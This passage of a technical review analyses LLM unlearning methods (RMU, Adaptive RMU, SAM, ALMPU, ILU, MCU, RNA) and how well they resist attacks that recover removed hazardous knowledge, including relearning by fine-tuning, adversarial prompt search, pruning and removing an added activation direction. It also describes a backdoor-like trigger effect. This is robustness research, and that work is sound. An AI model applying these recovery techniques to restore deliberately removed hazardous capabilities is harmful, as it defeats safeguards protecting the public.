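Sheshadri and colleagues' formula adds $\delta$ directly to the activation in the loss, giving $\|h_\theta(t) + \delta - c\,u\|^2$. Taken literally, this only moves the target to $c\,u - \delta$, and the trained layers never have to process a disturbed input. Their text instead reports the best results from disturbing the activations just before the unlearn layer, which then has to overcome the disturbance. If the trained layers are the usual 5, 6 and 7, only layer 7 receives disturbed input.

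To test relearning, they trained for up to 20 steps on a single batch of two forget-set examples and kept the highest accuracy from three checkpoints. The table gives percentages averaged over three seeds, with standard errors.

| Method | WMDP-Bio after relearning | WMDP-Cyber before | WMDP-Cyber after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50.3 ± 5.8 | 28.4 ± 0.8 | 35.0 ± 1.2 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 43.0 ± 7.4 | 24.4 ± 0.8 | 31.0 ± 2.0 |

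The 7.3-point gap in biology is smaller than its standard error of about 9.4 points. On cybersecurity, both models regained 6.6 points, so latent adversarial training lowered the starting score without slowing relearning. The adversarially trained model did recover a smaller share of the points it had lost, 35% against 45%, but only because it had lost more. The added training also lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on MMLU and 2.1 points on AGIEval, another test of general ability.

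### Disturbing the weights

Relearning changes weights, so Fan and colleagues disturb those instead. They use sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an existing technique that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho}\; L_{\text{forget}}(\theta + \delta) + \alpha\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Solving the inner problem exactly would take a lot of computation. To a first approximation, the loss rises fastest along its gradient $g$, so the worst disturbance is $\delta = \rho\, g/\|g\|$. Each step computes $g$ on a forget batch, moves the weights by $\delta$, and recomputes the forget gradient there. It then updates the undisturbed weights using this second gradient and the ordinary retain gradient. This roughly adds $\rho\,\|\nabla L_{\text{forget}}\|$ to the loss, which favours flat regions. For RMU, Fan and colleagues train layers 5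 to 7 but disturb layers 1 to 7.

The gain over plain RMU is small. Both models started at 34% accuracy on WMDP-Bio. After one pass over 20, 40 and 60 forget samples, accuracy rose to 61%, 63% and 64% for RMU and to 58%, 59% and 60% with SAM, averaged over five random draws of samples. MMLU accuracy was 57% for both.

SAM helped more with negative preference optimisation (NPO), a method that trains the model to give forget texts a lower probability than the original model did. With NPO and SAM, accuracy rose only from 26% to 30% after 20 samples, though it reached 55% after 60. The model's MMLU accuracy was just 42%.

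Fan and colleagues attribute RMU's weakness to the fact that it trains three layers, while an attacker can train all of them. Their comparison supports this, since disturbing layers 1 to 7 gave more protection than disturbing only layers 5 to 7.

The disturbance is also very small. They set $\rho$, the total length of the change across all disturbed weights, to 0.01. AdamW typically moves each weight by about the learning rate per step. RMU usually trains three MLP output matrices with about 176 million weights in total, so one step at its learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ covers a distance of roughly 0.66. An attacker using similar steps would leave the protected region almost immediately. Flatness may extend beyond that region, but the objective does not require it.

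SAM's disturbance may also point in a different direction from a real relearning attack. It raises RMU's forget loss by moving activations away from $c\,u$. If an activation sits at $c\,u + e$, where $e$ is a small leftover error, the loss rises fastest along $e$, which need not point toward the original activation. Sheshadri and colleagues' adversary is closer to a real attack in this respect because it is optimized to restore the model's predictions.

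### ALMPU: disturbing selected attention heads

In *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation* (AAAI 2026), Tian and Zhou present Adaptive Localized Memory Perturbation Unlearning (ALMPU). The method disturbs only certain attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer.

The first phase chooses the heads. With all weights frozen, every head $i$ in layer $l$ gets a vector of scaling factors $A_{l,i}$, which multiplies its output $z$ coordinate by coordinate:

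$$z \leftarrow (1 + A_{l,i}) \odot z$$

Training adjusts the factors to predict the forget texts better, with a penalty on their absolute size that keeps most of them near zero:

$$L_{\text{select}} = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_{l,i} \|A_{l,i}\|_1$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual next-token loss. ALMPU keeps the $K$ heads with the largest $\|A_{l,i}\|_2$. On Zephyr-7B, the high scores cluster in layers 5 to 9, around RMU's usual unlearn layer. A high score means adjusting the head helps the model predict the text of biology papers. Most of that text is benign, so a high-scoring head may not hold any hazardous knowledge.

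In the second phase, each chosen head gets a vector $\delta_{l,h}$ that the model adds to its output. Every batch has two stages. Stage 1 updates the weights $\theta$ with RMU's forget and retain losses. Stage 2 freezes the weights and trains the vectors to bring the model's predictions on forget texts back to those of the original:

$$L_{\text{head}} = \lambda_{\text{mem}}\,\text{MSE}\big(p_{\theta,\delta},\, p_{\text{original}}\big) + \lambda_{\text{reg}} \sum \|\delta_{l,h}\|^2$$

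This looks like adversarial training, with the vectors as the attack. That would require training the weights while the vectors are active, but Tian and Zhou write that stage 1 runs without them, and their algorithm applies them only in stage 2. The weight update therefore depends only on the current weights and the batch. Given the same starting model, batches and random direction, ALMPU would have exactly the same weights as RMU at every step. The algorithm returns only the weights, so the released model would be plain RMU.

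Before any relearning, WMDP-Bio accuracy was 29.9% with the selected heads disturbed and 36.1% with every head in RMU's layer disturbed. The choice of heads could not have made this difference if the vectors affected neither the weights nor the released model, so the code must differ from the algorithm as written.

The vectors may stay active during stage 1, in which case the weights would train against them, as the paper's discussion of robust directions suggests. Even then, only heads at or below the unlearn layer could affect the RMU loss. If that layer is 7, disturbing heads in layers 8 and 9 would not change the loss.

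The released model may instead contain the vectors, since the algorithm's header describes a model "with adversarial perturbations". But stage 2 trains those vectors to restore the original predictions, so including them should weaken unlearning. If the protection depended on them, anyone with the weights could also remove it by deleting a few added vectors. The published description does not specify which version produced the results.

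The relearning test fine-tunes the unlearned model on samples from the biology forget set. Tian and Zhou measure the "unlearning effect", which is 100% minus accuracy. After 10 samples, it fell from 70.9% to 51.6% for RMU and from 70.1% to 66.7% for ALMPU. The table converts their figures to WMDP-Bio accuracy, which was 64.6% before unlearning.

| Samples | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
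| RMU | 29.1 | 40.8 | 48.4 | 62.4 | 61.8 | 62.1 | 63.9 |
| NPO | 30.0 | 47.5 | 53.0 | 57.5 | 60.0 | 61.5 | 64.0 |
| ALMPU | 29.9 | 29.1 | 33.3 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 47.3 | 57.8 |

ALMPU delays relearning. A model unlearned with ALMPU takes about 31 samples to reach the accuracy that an RMU model reaches after 10, so an attacker needs roughly three times as much data. By 50 samples, the ALMPU model has regained about 80% of the accuracy it lost, and its accuracy is still rising.

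Careful head selection contributes less to this delay than the paper suggests. Disturbing every head in the layer gave slightly better protection at 50 samples, with an accuracy of 56.9%. Selection mainly improved forgetting before the attack. Tian and Zhou report no MMLU accuracy for any method, so the delay may have come with a loss of general knowledge.

In a second test, they fine-tuned on up to 500 samples of Wikitext. Accuracy afterwards was 31.5% for RMU and 31.9% for ALMPU, so plain RMU resisted relearning just as well. This test is easy for both methods because Wikitext is part of the retain set, so fine-tuning on it puts little pressure on the misdirected layers to change.

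### Penalising sensitivity to unrelated fine-tuning

RMU resists relearning much less when the unrelated fine-tuning data is not its own retain set. In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned RMU models on six ordinary tasks, including school mathematics, news classification and paraphrase detection, until performance on each task levelled off. WMDP-Bio accuracy rose from 32% before fine-tuning to 58%, averaged over the six tasks and three points during training. Someone adapting the model for news classification could unintentionally restore much of the hazardous knowledge.

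Their remedy, invariant LLM unlearning (ILU), adds a penalty computed on one unrelated dataset $D$:

$$L = L_{\text{RMU}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\Big(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\ell(w \cdot z_\theta;\, D)\Big|_{w=1}\Big)^2$$

Here $z_\theta$ is the model's logits, $\ell$ is its prediction loss and $w$ is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The idea comes from invariant risk minimisation, a method for finding models that are already optimal in several training environments. Wang and colleagues treat fine-tuning on $D$ as one such environment. Each training step computes the RMU losses as usual, adds the penalty on 48 problems from the mathematics dataset GSM8K, and updates the weights.

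The penalty asks for less than its motivation suggests. If $p_j$ is the model's probability for token $j$ and $y$ is the correct token, then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1} = \mathbb{E}_D\Big[\sum_j p_j z_j - z_y\Big].$$

This single number is zero when the loss on maths problems would not fall if the model made all its predictions slightly more or less confident. Even then, the loss can have large gradients with respect to the model's weights. Fine-tuning evidently still changed the ILU model, since it learned the six tasks about as well as the RMU model, with an average accuracy of 82.3% against 82.4%.

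ILU nonetheless has the strongest results of any method here against unrelated fine-tuning. The same average of WMDP-Bio accuracy was 35% with ILU, compared with 58% for RMU, and MMLU accuracy before fine-tuning was unchanged at about 57.5%. ILU also protected against fine-tuning on tasks not used in the penalty. Adding two more datasets to the penalty did not help, and using the forget set itself gave less protection.

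It remains unclear how ILU's penalty on confidence protects against relearning. Wang and colleagues describe the protection, though only for NPO, by comparing the directions in which unlearning and later fine-tuning move the weights. With plain NPO, fine-tuning partly reversed the unlearning direction (a cosine of −0.41), while with ILU the two directions were nearly at right angles (0.09).

ILU is also sensitive to $\lambda$. At 0.05 the penalty gave little protection, and values above 0.1 could weaken forgetting. The penalty's extra computation increased training time from 15 to 118 minutes with NPO on Llama-3-8B.

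Wang and colleagues also tested relearning on the forget set itself, using one pass over 60 samples, as Fan and colleagues had done. Both groups used Zephyr-7B. The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy before and after relearning.

| Method | Fan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 34 → 64 | 32 → 64 |
| RMU with SAM | 34 → 60 | 34 → 40 |
| RMU with ILU | not tested | 32 → 46 |

SAM's benefit is 4 points in one paper and 24 in the other. The groups share several members, and both tests use the same model, sample count and number of passes. One known difference is the retain weight, which Fan and colleagues searched between 800 and 1,600 and Wang and colleagues between 1 and 10. The retain weight alone did not protect plain RMU, which recovered to 64% in both papers, but it may change how much SAM helps. A difference in the attack's settings could also explain the gap. SAM's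 effect on RMU will remain uncertain until someone repeats the test under both sets of conditions.

### Why some changes reverse easily

The methods so far try to make the model withstand an attack without identifying which of the changes made by unlearning the attack undoes. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* investigates this by applying principal component analysis to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on forget texts. The analysis yields perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and thousands of minor ones account for the rest.

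The paper then measures how far each component returns after relearning. If $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ are the activations of the original, unlearned and relearned models, the recovery ratio along direction $v_k$ is

$$R_k = \frac{\langle h_u - h_r,\, v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_k\rangle}.$$

A value of 1 means that the activation has returned to its original position along $v_k$, and 0 means that it has not moved back. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed over 90% of that change. Minor components changed less and recovered less. The same pattern appeared with RMU.

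A simplified model explains the difference. Near the starting weights, the network behaves almost linearly, and relearning texts vary along much the same directions as the forget texts. A component with variance $\sigma_k^2$ then gets a learning signal in proportion to that variance, which gives

$$R_k \approx 1 - e^{-a\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

after $T$ steps, for some constant $a$. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time the first has recovered 99%, the second has recovered only about 4.5%. With 100 times as many steps, it would reach 99% too, so on this account minor components only buy time.

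The paper also gives a reason why recovery might stall altogether. Dominant components reflect features that many texts share, such as topic and syntax, so their gradients point in similar directions across texts. Because minor components reflect what is particular to each text, their gradients largely cancel within a batch, and fine-tuning on some texts cannot restore the details of others.

Both arguments concern the return of the original activations. An attacker needs only the right answers, and fine-tuning might find them by another route.

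The theory also applies less well to RMU than the measurements do. The proof that unlearning concentrates on dominant components treats the target's contribution as a small error term. RMU's target is $c\,u$, so its contribution is $c^2 u u^\top$, which has size $c^2$ and is not small when the method depends on a long target.

Start tokens may also account for part of the pattern, because the analysis includes every token position. In a 512-token text where the start token has norm 100 and the others have norm 3, the start token contributes about 20 to the average squared norm, while all the others together contribute 9. The first component could then mostly indicate where a text begins.

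### RMU-MCU and its gradient

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) aims the forget loss at the components that recover slowly. Before unlearning, it runs the original model on the forget set, records the activations, and finds their mean direction $v_0$ and their top $K-1$ principal components. The operator $P$ removes all $K$ of these directions:

$$P h = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \langle h, v_k\rangle\, v_k$$

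The RMU version then replaces the activation in the forget loss with its projection:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{t \in x} \|P h_\theta(t) - c\,u\|^2\Big]$$

Each training step computes this loss on forget texts, adds RMU's retain loss and updates the weights. The directions stay fixed. Training stops when the model's loss on Wikitext rises to a set limit.

The paper gives the gradient as proportional to $P h - c\,u$, which still contains whatever part of $u$ lies along the dominant directions. The correct gradient does not. For a true projection, $P^\top = P$ and $P^2 = P$, so

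$$\nabla_h \|P h - c\,u\|^2 = 2P^\top(P h - c\,u) = 2P(h - c\,u).$$

The whole gradient lies in the minor subspace, which is better than the paper's formula suggests. Splitting the loss shows the same thing:

$$\|P h - c\,u\|^2 = \|P(h - c\,u)\|^2 + \|(I - P)\,c\,u\|^2$$

The second term is a constant that training cannot reduce, so RMU-MCU is RMU restricted to the minor components, with the dominant ones left free. If the dominant components do mostly describe start tokens, this has the useful side effect of keeping those tokens from swamping the forget loss. The drawback is that a long dominant part that stays in place reduces the effect of the change, as happens with a short target at a deep layer, so the target may need to be longer than in plain RMU.

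All of this assumes that $P$ is a projection, which the formula does not guarantee. Principal components are perpendicular to one another but not necessarily to the mean direction. If $v_0$ and $v_1$ have a cosine of 0.5, applying the formula to $v_1$ subtracts $0.5\,v_0$ and then $v_1$, leaving $-0.5\,v_0$, which still lies along a dominant direction. The gradient is then $2P(P h - c\,u)$, which can also have a component along the dominant directions. Making the $K$ directions perpendicular first would solve the problem with almost no extra computation.

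### RMU-MCU after relearning

The relearning test splits the questions into two groups with little information in common, one with 80% of them and the other with 20%. The model unlearns both groups, then relearns from the larger one, and the test measures accuracy on the smaller. Any improvement there has to come from knowledge still in the weights, because relearning never covers those facts. Relearning lasts 100 epochs for WMDP and 30 for Years, a set of 20th-century events and their dates. The reported score is the highest smoothed accuracy during relearning.

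The table shows accuracy before and after relearning. CIR, the method from *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations*, filters the weight updates and leaves the loss unchanged.

| Method | WMDP-Cyber | WMDP-Bio | Years | MMLU (Cyber / Bio / Years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 | 52.8 / 45.5 / 56.8 |
| + MCU | 28.8 → 53.9 | 28.0 → 48.7 | 30.8 → 54.9 | 49.3 / 46.5 / 52.0 |
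| + SAM | 28.3 → 53.5 | 27.2 → 49.0 | 34.0 → 65.6 | 52.7 / 51.9 / 54.9 |
| + CIR | 28.0 → 50.5 | 27.9 → 47.6 | 30.7 → 37.4 | 64.1 / 63.7 / 57.1 |
| + CIR + SAM | 24.7 → 49.2 | 24.2 → 33.0 | 29.7 → 36.6 | 64.4 / 57.2 / 57.1 |
| + CIR + MCU | 31.7 → 43.3 | 32.2 → 39.5 | 31.7 → 33.7 | 64.7 / 63.5 / 57.2 |

Adding MCU to plain RMU makes almost no difference on WMDP. It lowers accuracy after relearning by 0.7 points on cybersecurity and 1.1 on biology. The smaller groups have about 41 and 29 questions, so one question is worth 2.4 and 3.4 points respectively. On Years, adding MCU lowers accuracy by 9.4 points, but it also lowers MMLU accuracy by nearly five.

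The benefit is clearer when MCU is added to CIR, where it lowers accuracy after relearning by 7.2, 8.1 and 3.7 points at about the same MMLU accuracy. The paper also emphasises how much less accuracy rises during the attack, but this overstates the benefit because the MCU models started up to 4.3 points higher. On biology, CIR with SAM ended even lower, at 33.0%, but lost another six points of MMLU accuracy.

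The form of a weight update may explain why MCU needs CIR. In a linear layer with input $a$ and output gradient $g$, one step changes the weights in proportion to $g a^\top$. The output for another input $a'$ then shifts in proportion to $g\,(a \cdot a')$. MCU keeps the gradient at the unlearn layer within the minor components but does not change $a$. If $a$ consists mostly of dominant components, the update affects every text that shares them, and relearning on any such text can reverse it. CIR removes the dominant part of both $a$ and $g$.

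These RMU baselines are weak. Plain RMU lost 8 to 20 points of MMLU accuracy, compared with about one point in the standard Zephyr-7B setup. For WMDP, the retain texts came from the same fields as the forget texts, and RMU-type methods had already done badly under that condition on Zephyr-7B.

The paper's more careful checks use another forget loss, MLP Breaking, which pushes each MLP's output toward a right angle with its original value. With that loss and CIR, removing the dominant components left cybersecurity accuracy at 31.6% after relearning. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 37.6%, about the same as removing none. This is good evidence that the choice of components to ignore matters. The comparison at equal initial forgetting, the runs on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, and an attack that trains activations to match the original model's also favour MCU. None of these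 checks used RMU, so the evidence for RMU-MCU comes from one model and one set of attack settings.

### How much relearning each test allowed

The tests differ enormously in size. The table gives the largest relearning run on forget-set material in each paper and the resulting WMDP-Bio accuracy.

| Test | Material | Passes | RMU | RMU with the added method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 2 samples | up to 20 | 50.3 | 43.0 |
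| Tian and Zhou | 50 samples | not reported | 63.9 | 57.8 |
| Fan and colleagues | 60 samples | 1 | 64 | 60 |
| Wang and colleagues | 60 samples | 1 | 64 | 46 |
| *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* | about 350 short sentences | 100 | 49.8 | 48.7 (39.5 with CIR) |

The last test uses nearly 600 times as many examples as a single pass over 60 samples, although each example is shorter. Plain RMU still recovered less in that test. The test questions covered facts absent from the relearning texts, the score was the probability of the right option, and this RMU model had already lost much of its general ability. The accuracies in the table can therefore be compared only within a row.

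Within a row, whether a method seems to work can depend on the size of the relearning run. ALMPU's accuracy was 33.3% after 10 samples, and a test that ended there would have shown it almost unaffected, but after 50 samples it was 57.8%. Wang and colleagues ran their unrelated tasks until performance levelled off, but stopped relearning on the forget set after one pass, when ILU was already up 14 points. A longer run might show a plateau or a full recovery.

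## Do the norm-scaled and additive variants resist recovery?

The methods trained to withstand relearning start from plain RMU, so their results do not show how well Adaptive RMU or additive targets would resist it. Other tests suggest that hazardous knowledge is roughly as easy to recover from these variants as from plain RMU. On Zephyr-7B, removing one direction from the activations at each layer restores nearly all of the lost biology accuracy, whether the target was meant to replace activations or add to them.

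Papers on unlearning call a model robust in at least four different senses:

- Robustness to adversarial prompts means that an attacker who can change only the input cannot bring the forgotten knowledge out.
- Robustness to changes in activations means that an attacker who has the weights cannot restore the knowledge by editing what the model computes, without any training. Pruning, which sets selected weights to zero, is a closely related test.
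- Robustness to relearning means that further fine-tuning does not bring the knowledge back.
- Robustness to forget-set words in harmless prompts involves no attacker. A question on an unrelated subject that happens to mention a virus should get the same answer as before unlearning.

### Why RMU might block prompt search

The strongest prompt attacks use an automatic search. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the standard example, adds tokens to a prompt and uses the gradient of a loss to estimate which replacements would make a chosen answer more likely. Dang and colleagues argue that RMU leaves this search without a useful gradient. Let $e_i$ be the vector that encodes token $i$, $J$ the attacker's loss and $g$ the layers after the unlearn layer. By the chain rule,

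$$\nabla_{e_i} J = \Big(\frac{\partial h}{\partial e_i}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_h J(g(h)).$$

As in their argument about logits, they assume that every forget token has the representation $h = c\,u + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small random error. Since $c\,u$ is fixed, changing a token would barely change $h$, and the gradient would be close to zero. To support this, they cite an earlier qualitative test in which Li and colleagues' RMU model resisted GCG.

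A small error is not enough to support the argument, because a small quantity can still change quickly. For example, $0.01\sin(100s)$ never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 1. Dang and colleagues' assumption about individual tokens is also stronger than their averaged loss requires.

The position of the added tokens also matters. Dang and colleagues consider tokens placed after the hazardous question, when the model has already read it, while later tests place them before it. The activations of a harmless-looking prefix should then stay roughly ordinary, since later tokens cannot affect them. Later layers can use these activations to compute the answer, which gives the search a gradient that RMU does not block.

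A gradient of exactly zero would mean only that small changes to the current prompt have no effect, not that the knowledge is gone. A very different prompt might still recover it, and the later layers might still answer correctly if they received a different activation.

### Recovery tests on three targets

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* directly tested recovery on RMU, Adaptive RMU and the random steering vector, a variant that adds a fixed random vector to the original activation. All three models are versions of Zephyr-7B with layer 7 as the unlearn layer. The settings were $c = 6.5$ for RMU, $\beta = 3$ for Adaptive RMU and $c = 10$ for the random steering vector. The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy under attacks that used the biology forget set. The original model scored 64.5%.

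| Test | RMU | Adaptive RMU | Random steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 28.0 | 29.4 | 27.8 |
| Reading the answer from the last layer | 27.7 | 27.9 | 27.2 |
| Prompt search | 30.9 | 43.9 | 37.0 |
| Pruning | 57.7 | 57.0 | 57.8 |
| Removing the added direction | 64.0 | 64.8 | 61.9 |

Prompt search recovered 41% of the accuracy that Adaptive RMU had removed, compared with 8% for RMU. When the search was based on the cybersecurity forget set, biology accuracy was also higher for Adaptive RMU, at 41.3% against 27.4% for RMU. Norm scaling may therefore have weakened resistance to adversarial prompts.

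The size of that gap is uncertain. *Beyond Forgetting*, which used the same kind of search, optimised a single prefix on five questions and applied it to the whole benchmark, so one unusually effective prefix can change the result considerably. A change to the retain loss that should have little to do with prompt search raised RMU's score under attack from 30.9% to 42.8% and lowered Adaptive RMU's from 43.9% to 34.6%. Ranking the methods would require several unlearned models and several searches per model.

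The random steering vector is a useful check on the gradient argument. If its loss reaches zero, then $h = h_0 + c\,v$ and

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial e_i} = \frac{\partial h_0}{\partial e_i},$$

so the activation responds to token changes exactly as it did before unlearning. The next layer's normalisation weakens this response, by a factor of about 3.5 for an activation of norm 3 at right angles to $v$, but does not remove it. The model nonetheless resisted the search at least as well as Adaptive RMU. SimNPO, which lowers the probability of forget texts and has no target vector, held accuracy to 29.7% in one version. Constant activations are therefore not necessary for resistance to prompt search. It may simply be difficult for a short prefix to undo a large internal disturbance.

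### Removing the added direction

Removing the direction that unlearning added restores about 99% of the biology accuracy lost to RMU and, with the cybersecurity forget set, about 71% of the cybersecurity accuracy. This recovery is much clearer evidence about what remains in the model than a failed prompt search.

The test runs hazardous prompts through the unlearned model and the original, averages the difference between their activations at each layer, and then removes that direction from the unlearned model. Suppose unlearning has added $k\,r$ to an activation, where $r$ is a unit vector. Removing the component along $r$ gives

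$$(I - rr^\top)(h_0 + k\,r) = (I - rr^\top)\,h_0.$$

The length $k$ cancels out, so a longer target does not protect against this test. Consistent with this, Adaptive RMU recovered as fully as RMU.

To prevent recovery, the trained layers would have to cancel the original activation. If a hazardous token's activation were just $c\,u$, removing $u$ would leave nothing for the later layers to use, and accuracy would stay near 25%. The recovery to 64% means that the activation still contained most of the information that distinguishes one prompt from another. This supports the earlier suggestion that RMU mostly adds to an activation rather than replacing it. It also contradicts the gradient argument's assumption that the error $\epsilon$ is random noise, because the model could not use random noise to answer biology questions.

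These tests are better as diagnostics than as simulations of a realistic attack, because they give the attacker the original model, and anyone who has that model doesn't need to repair the unlearned one. They don't measure how well an attacker could estimate the direction without the original model.

The comparison also provides little evidence about long targets. With $\beta = 3$, an activation of norm 3 gets a target of length 9, only slightly longer than RMU's 6.5. Adaptive RMU's main advantage is at deeper layers, where its targets are far longer, and neither paper reports attacks on a model unlearned there. The algebra would apply at any depth if training still mostly added a vector. That seems likely at deep layers, because there is more to cancel.

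### Additive targets with random and concept vectors

*Beyond Forgetting* ran similar attacks on additive targets. The table again shows WMDP-Bio accuracy on Zephyr-7B, and the attacks used data from the biology forget set. The original model scored 63.9%.

| Test | Random | Truthfulness | Positive sentiment | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 26.8 | 29.7 | 26.5 | 26.2 |
| Prompt search | 30.1 | 33.1 | 26.3 | 41.4 |
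| Pruning | 57.2 | 56.1 | 49.9 | 47.6 |
| Removing the added direction | 62.8 | 62.8 | 63.8 | 62.5 |
| Fine-tuning on five samples | 59.0 | 25.3 | 29.1 | 44.8 |

Removing the added direction works for every vector, as expected, because an additive target leaves $h_0$ intact. The only permanent loss is the part of $h_0$ that already lay along the added direction. If the cosine between $h_0$ and that direction is 0.1, the lost part makes up 1% of the activation's squared length. General knowledge also recovered, with MMLU accuracy rising to between 57.4% and 58.1%, compared with 58.4% for the original model.

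The choice of vector seems to matter more for fine-tuning. Five samples restored most of the biology accuracy after training with a random vector, but almost none after training with the truthfulness or sentiment vector. This is not enough to conclude that concept vectors resist relearning, because three passes over five samples amount to only 15 updates, and the results with more samples showed full recovery from a small number of forget-set or related texts. The truthfulness model's MMLU accuracy also fell from 54.9% to 47.4% during this fine-tuning, so its low WMDP score may partly reflect new damage.

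Relearning uncovers old knowledge, as one result shows especially clearly. After fine-tuning on five samples from the cybersecurity forget set, the random-vector model's biology accuracy rose from 26.8% to 58.1%. Five passages about computer security cannot teach a model biology, so fine-tuning more likely trained it to stop adding the random vector, which had blocked both subjects.

Projecting activations onto the vocabulary, which gives a model's provisional answer at each layer, did not reveal the forgotten answers at any layer of the additive models. This shows only that the added vector hides the answer from that method. The same method did recover knowledge at middle layers of models trained with representational ablation, which pushes activations away from a concept. These models had forgotten less to begin with, and fine-tuning on five biology samples brought all four to between 58.1%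 and 63.8%.

*Beyond Forgetting* itself acknowledges that its methods may only mask knowledge. Its experiments fit that description well.

### Relearning with Adaptive RMU

Relearning results for Adaptive RMU are harder to compare with those for other variants because *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* published the accuracies only as curves. It fine-tuned its unlearned models on 5 to 1,000 forget-set samples. Fine-tuning on either hazardous subject restored knowledge of both. Fine-tuning on Wikitext left accuracy well below its original level, but this was again an easy test because Wikitext was the retain set.

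A longer target might slow relearning even though it cannot prevent the removal of a direction. AdamW's steps have a roughly fixed size, so undoing a vector of length 150 could take more updates than undoing one of length 6.5. But fine-tuning needs only to stop the neurons that write the vector from firing, or shorten the vector until later layers can use the original activation again. Varying $\beta$ at a deep layer while holding MMLU accuracy constant would show which effect is larger.

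### Harmless questions with forget-set words

Users can disrupt an unlearned model without attacking it. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* showed this with the altered MMLU questions mentioned earlier, in which "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the biology forget set, replaces one wrong option. The original Zephyr-7B scores 59.8% on the altered questions and 58.4% on the unaltered ones, presumably because the new option is easy to rule out.

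The unlearned models do much worse. RMU's accuracy falls from 56.8% to 47.3%, Adaptive RMU's from 56.7% to 43.3% and the random steering vector's from 56.6% to 48.8%. We would see these drops if the word turned about 30%, 42% and 25% of the answers, respectively, into random guesses and left the rest unchanged. The drop rates given earlier, which come from the paper's text, differ somewhat from these scores. By those rates, RMU does better than the random steering vector, but Adaptive RMU still does worst.

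RMU is far more fragile on two other models. On Llama-3-8B, accuracy falls from 60.3% on ordinary questions to 34.4% on altered ones. On Mistral-7B, it falls from 58.2% to 27.2%, barely above chance. A standard MMLU score doesn't measure this problem, because few MMLU questions mention anything from the forget set.

The paper compares this behaviour to a backdoor, a response planted during training that a particular trigger sets off. The forget loss trains the model to produce the target vector on hazardous text, and some words are apparently enough to trigger that response in any text. Raising $c$ or $\beta$ at layer 7 lowered accuracy on the altered questions further, as one would expect if a longer vector disrupts more of the computation.

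The paper recommends early unlearn layers because deeper ones need larger coefficients, but it bases this on a sweep at a single layer. The sweep does not quite support the recommendation, because the disruption probably depends on the vector's length relative to the activation norm, and Adaptive RMU holds that ratio constant across layers.

Longer phrases from the forget texts cause more trouble. The researchers chose the phrases closest in meaning to their source documents and again replaced wrong options with them. The arrows in the table show the effect of adding random noise during training, which is the paper's proposed remedy.

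| Phrase length | RMU | Adaptive RMU | Random steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 52.7 → 52.1 | 49.3 → 54.7 | 53.0 → 56.4 |
| 4 words | 48.3 → 47.5 | 44.4 → 50.0 | 49.9 → 54.2 |
| 8 words | 44.6 → 42.8 | 42.0 → 54.7 | 46.4 → 48.1 |
| 16 words | 41.8 → 41.4 | 39.8 → 50.0 | 43.7 → 44.2 |

Adaptive RMU's last two scores with noise are probably printing errors. They are identical to the scores for two and four words, and the improvements printed beside them (5.4 and 5.6 points) do not match the differences between the scores.

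### Random noise augmentation

The remedy, random noise augmentation (RNA), changes only the retain loss. It replaces the retain target $h_0$ with $h_0 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance $\nu$ in each coordinate. RNA needs no extra pass through the model.

| Method | WMDP | MMLU | MMLU with "SARS-CoV-2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.4 | 58.4 | 59.8 |
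| RMU | 28.2 → 29.8 | 56.8 → 56.9 | 47.3 → 52.3 |
| Adaptive RMU | 28.6 → 30.0 | 56.7 → 56.4 | 43.3 → 56.6 |
| Random steering vector | 28.4 → 29.6 | 56.6 → 57.1 | 48.8 → 56.4 |

With this one word, RNA almost eliminates the problem for Adaptive RMU and the random steering vector, while weakening forgetting by little more than one point. It helps RMU less, and not at all on the longer phrases. Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to reduce overfitting, improved RMU by about two points but made Adaptive RMU worse.

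The comparison somewhat favours RNA because the researchers tried ten noise levels for each method and reported the best, but used one setting each for weight decay and dropout. If they chose the noise level by its score on the altered questions, part of RNA's gain may come from that selection.

RNA also improved answers to real questions in neighbouring subjects. On Llama-3-8B, it raised college biology accuracy from 34.7% with RMU to 60.4%, while WMDP accuracy rose by 3.2 points. On Mistral-7B, it raised college biology accuracy from 25.0% to 38.1% with no change in WMDP accuracy. The biology gains may matter more in practice than the results with an inserted virus name.

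It is less clear why RNA works. As with the redrawn steering vector, averaging the loss over the noise only adds a constant:

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\|h_\theta - h_0 - \delta\|^2\big] = \|h_\theta - h_0\|^2 + \nu d,$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates. On average, RNA therefore has the same gradient as the original loss.

The noise can still affect training through the optimiser. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Random gradients from the retain loss would make that divisor larger for weights that ordinary text uses, so training would change those weights less. This would protect harmless prompts and weaken forgetting a little, which matches the results on Zephyr-7B.

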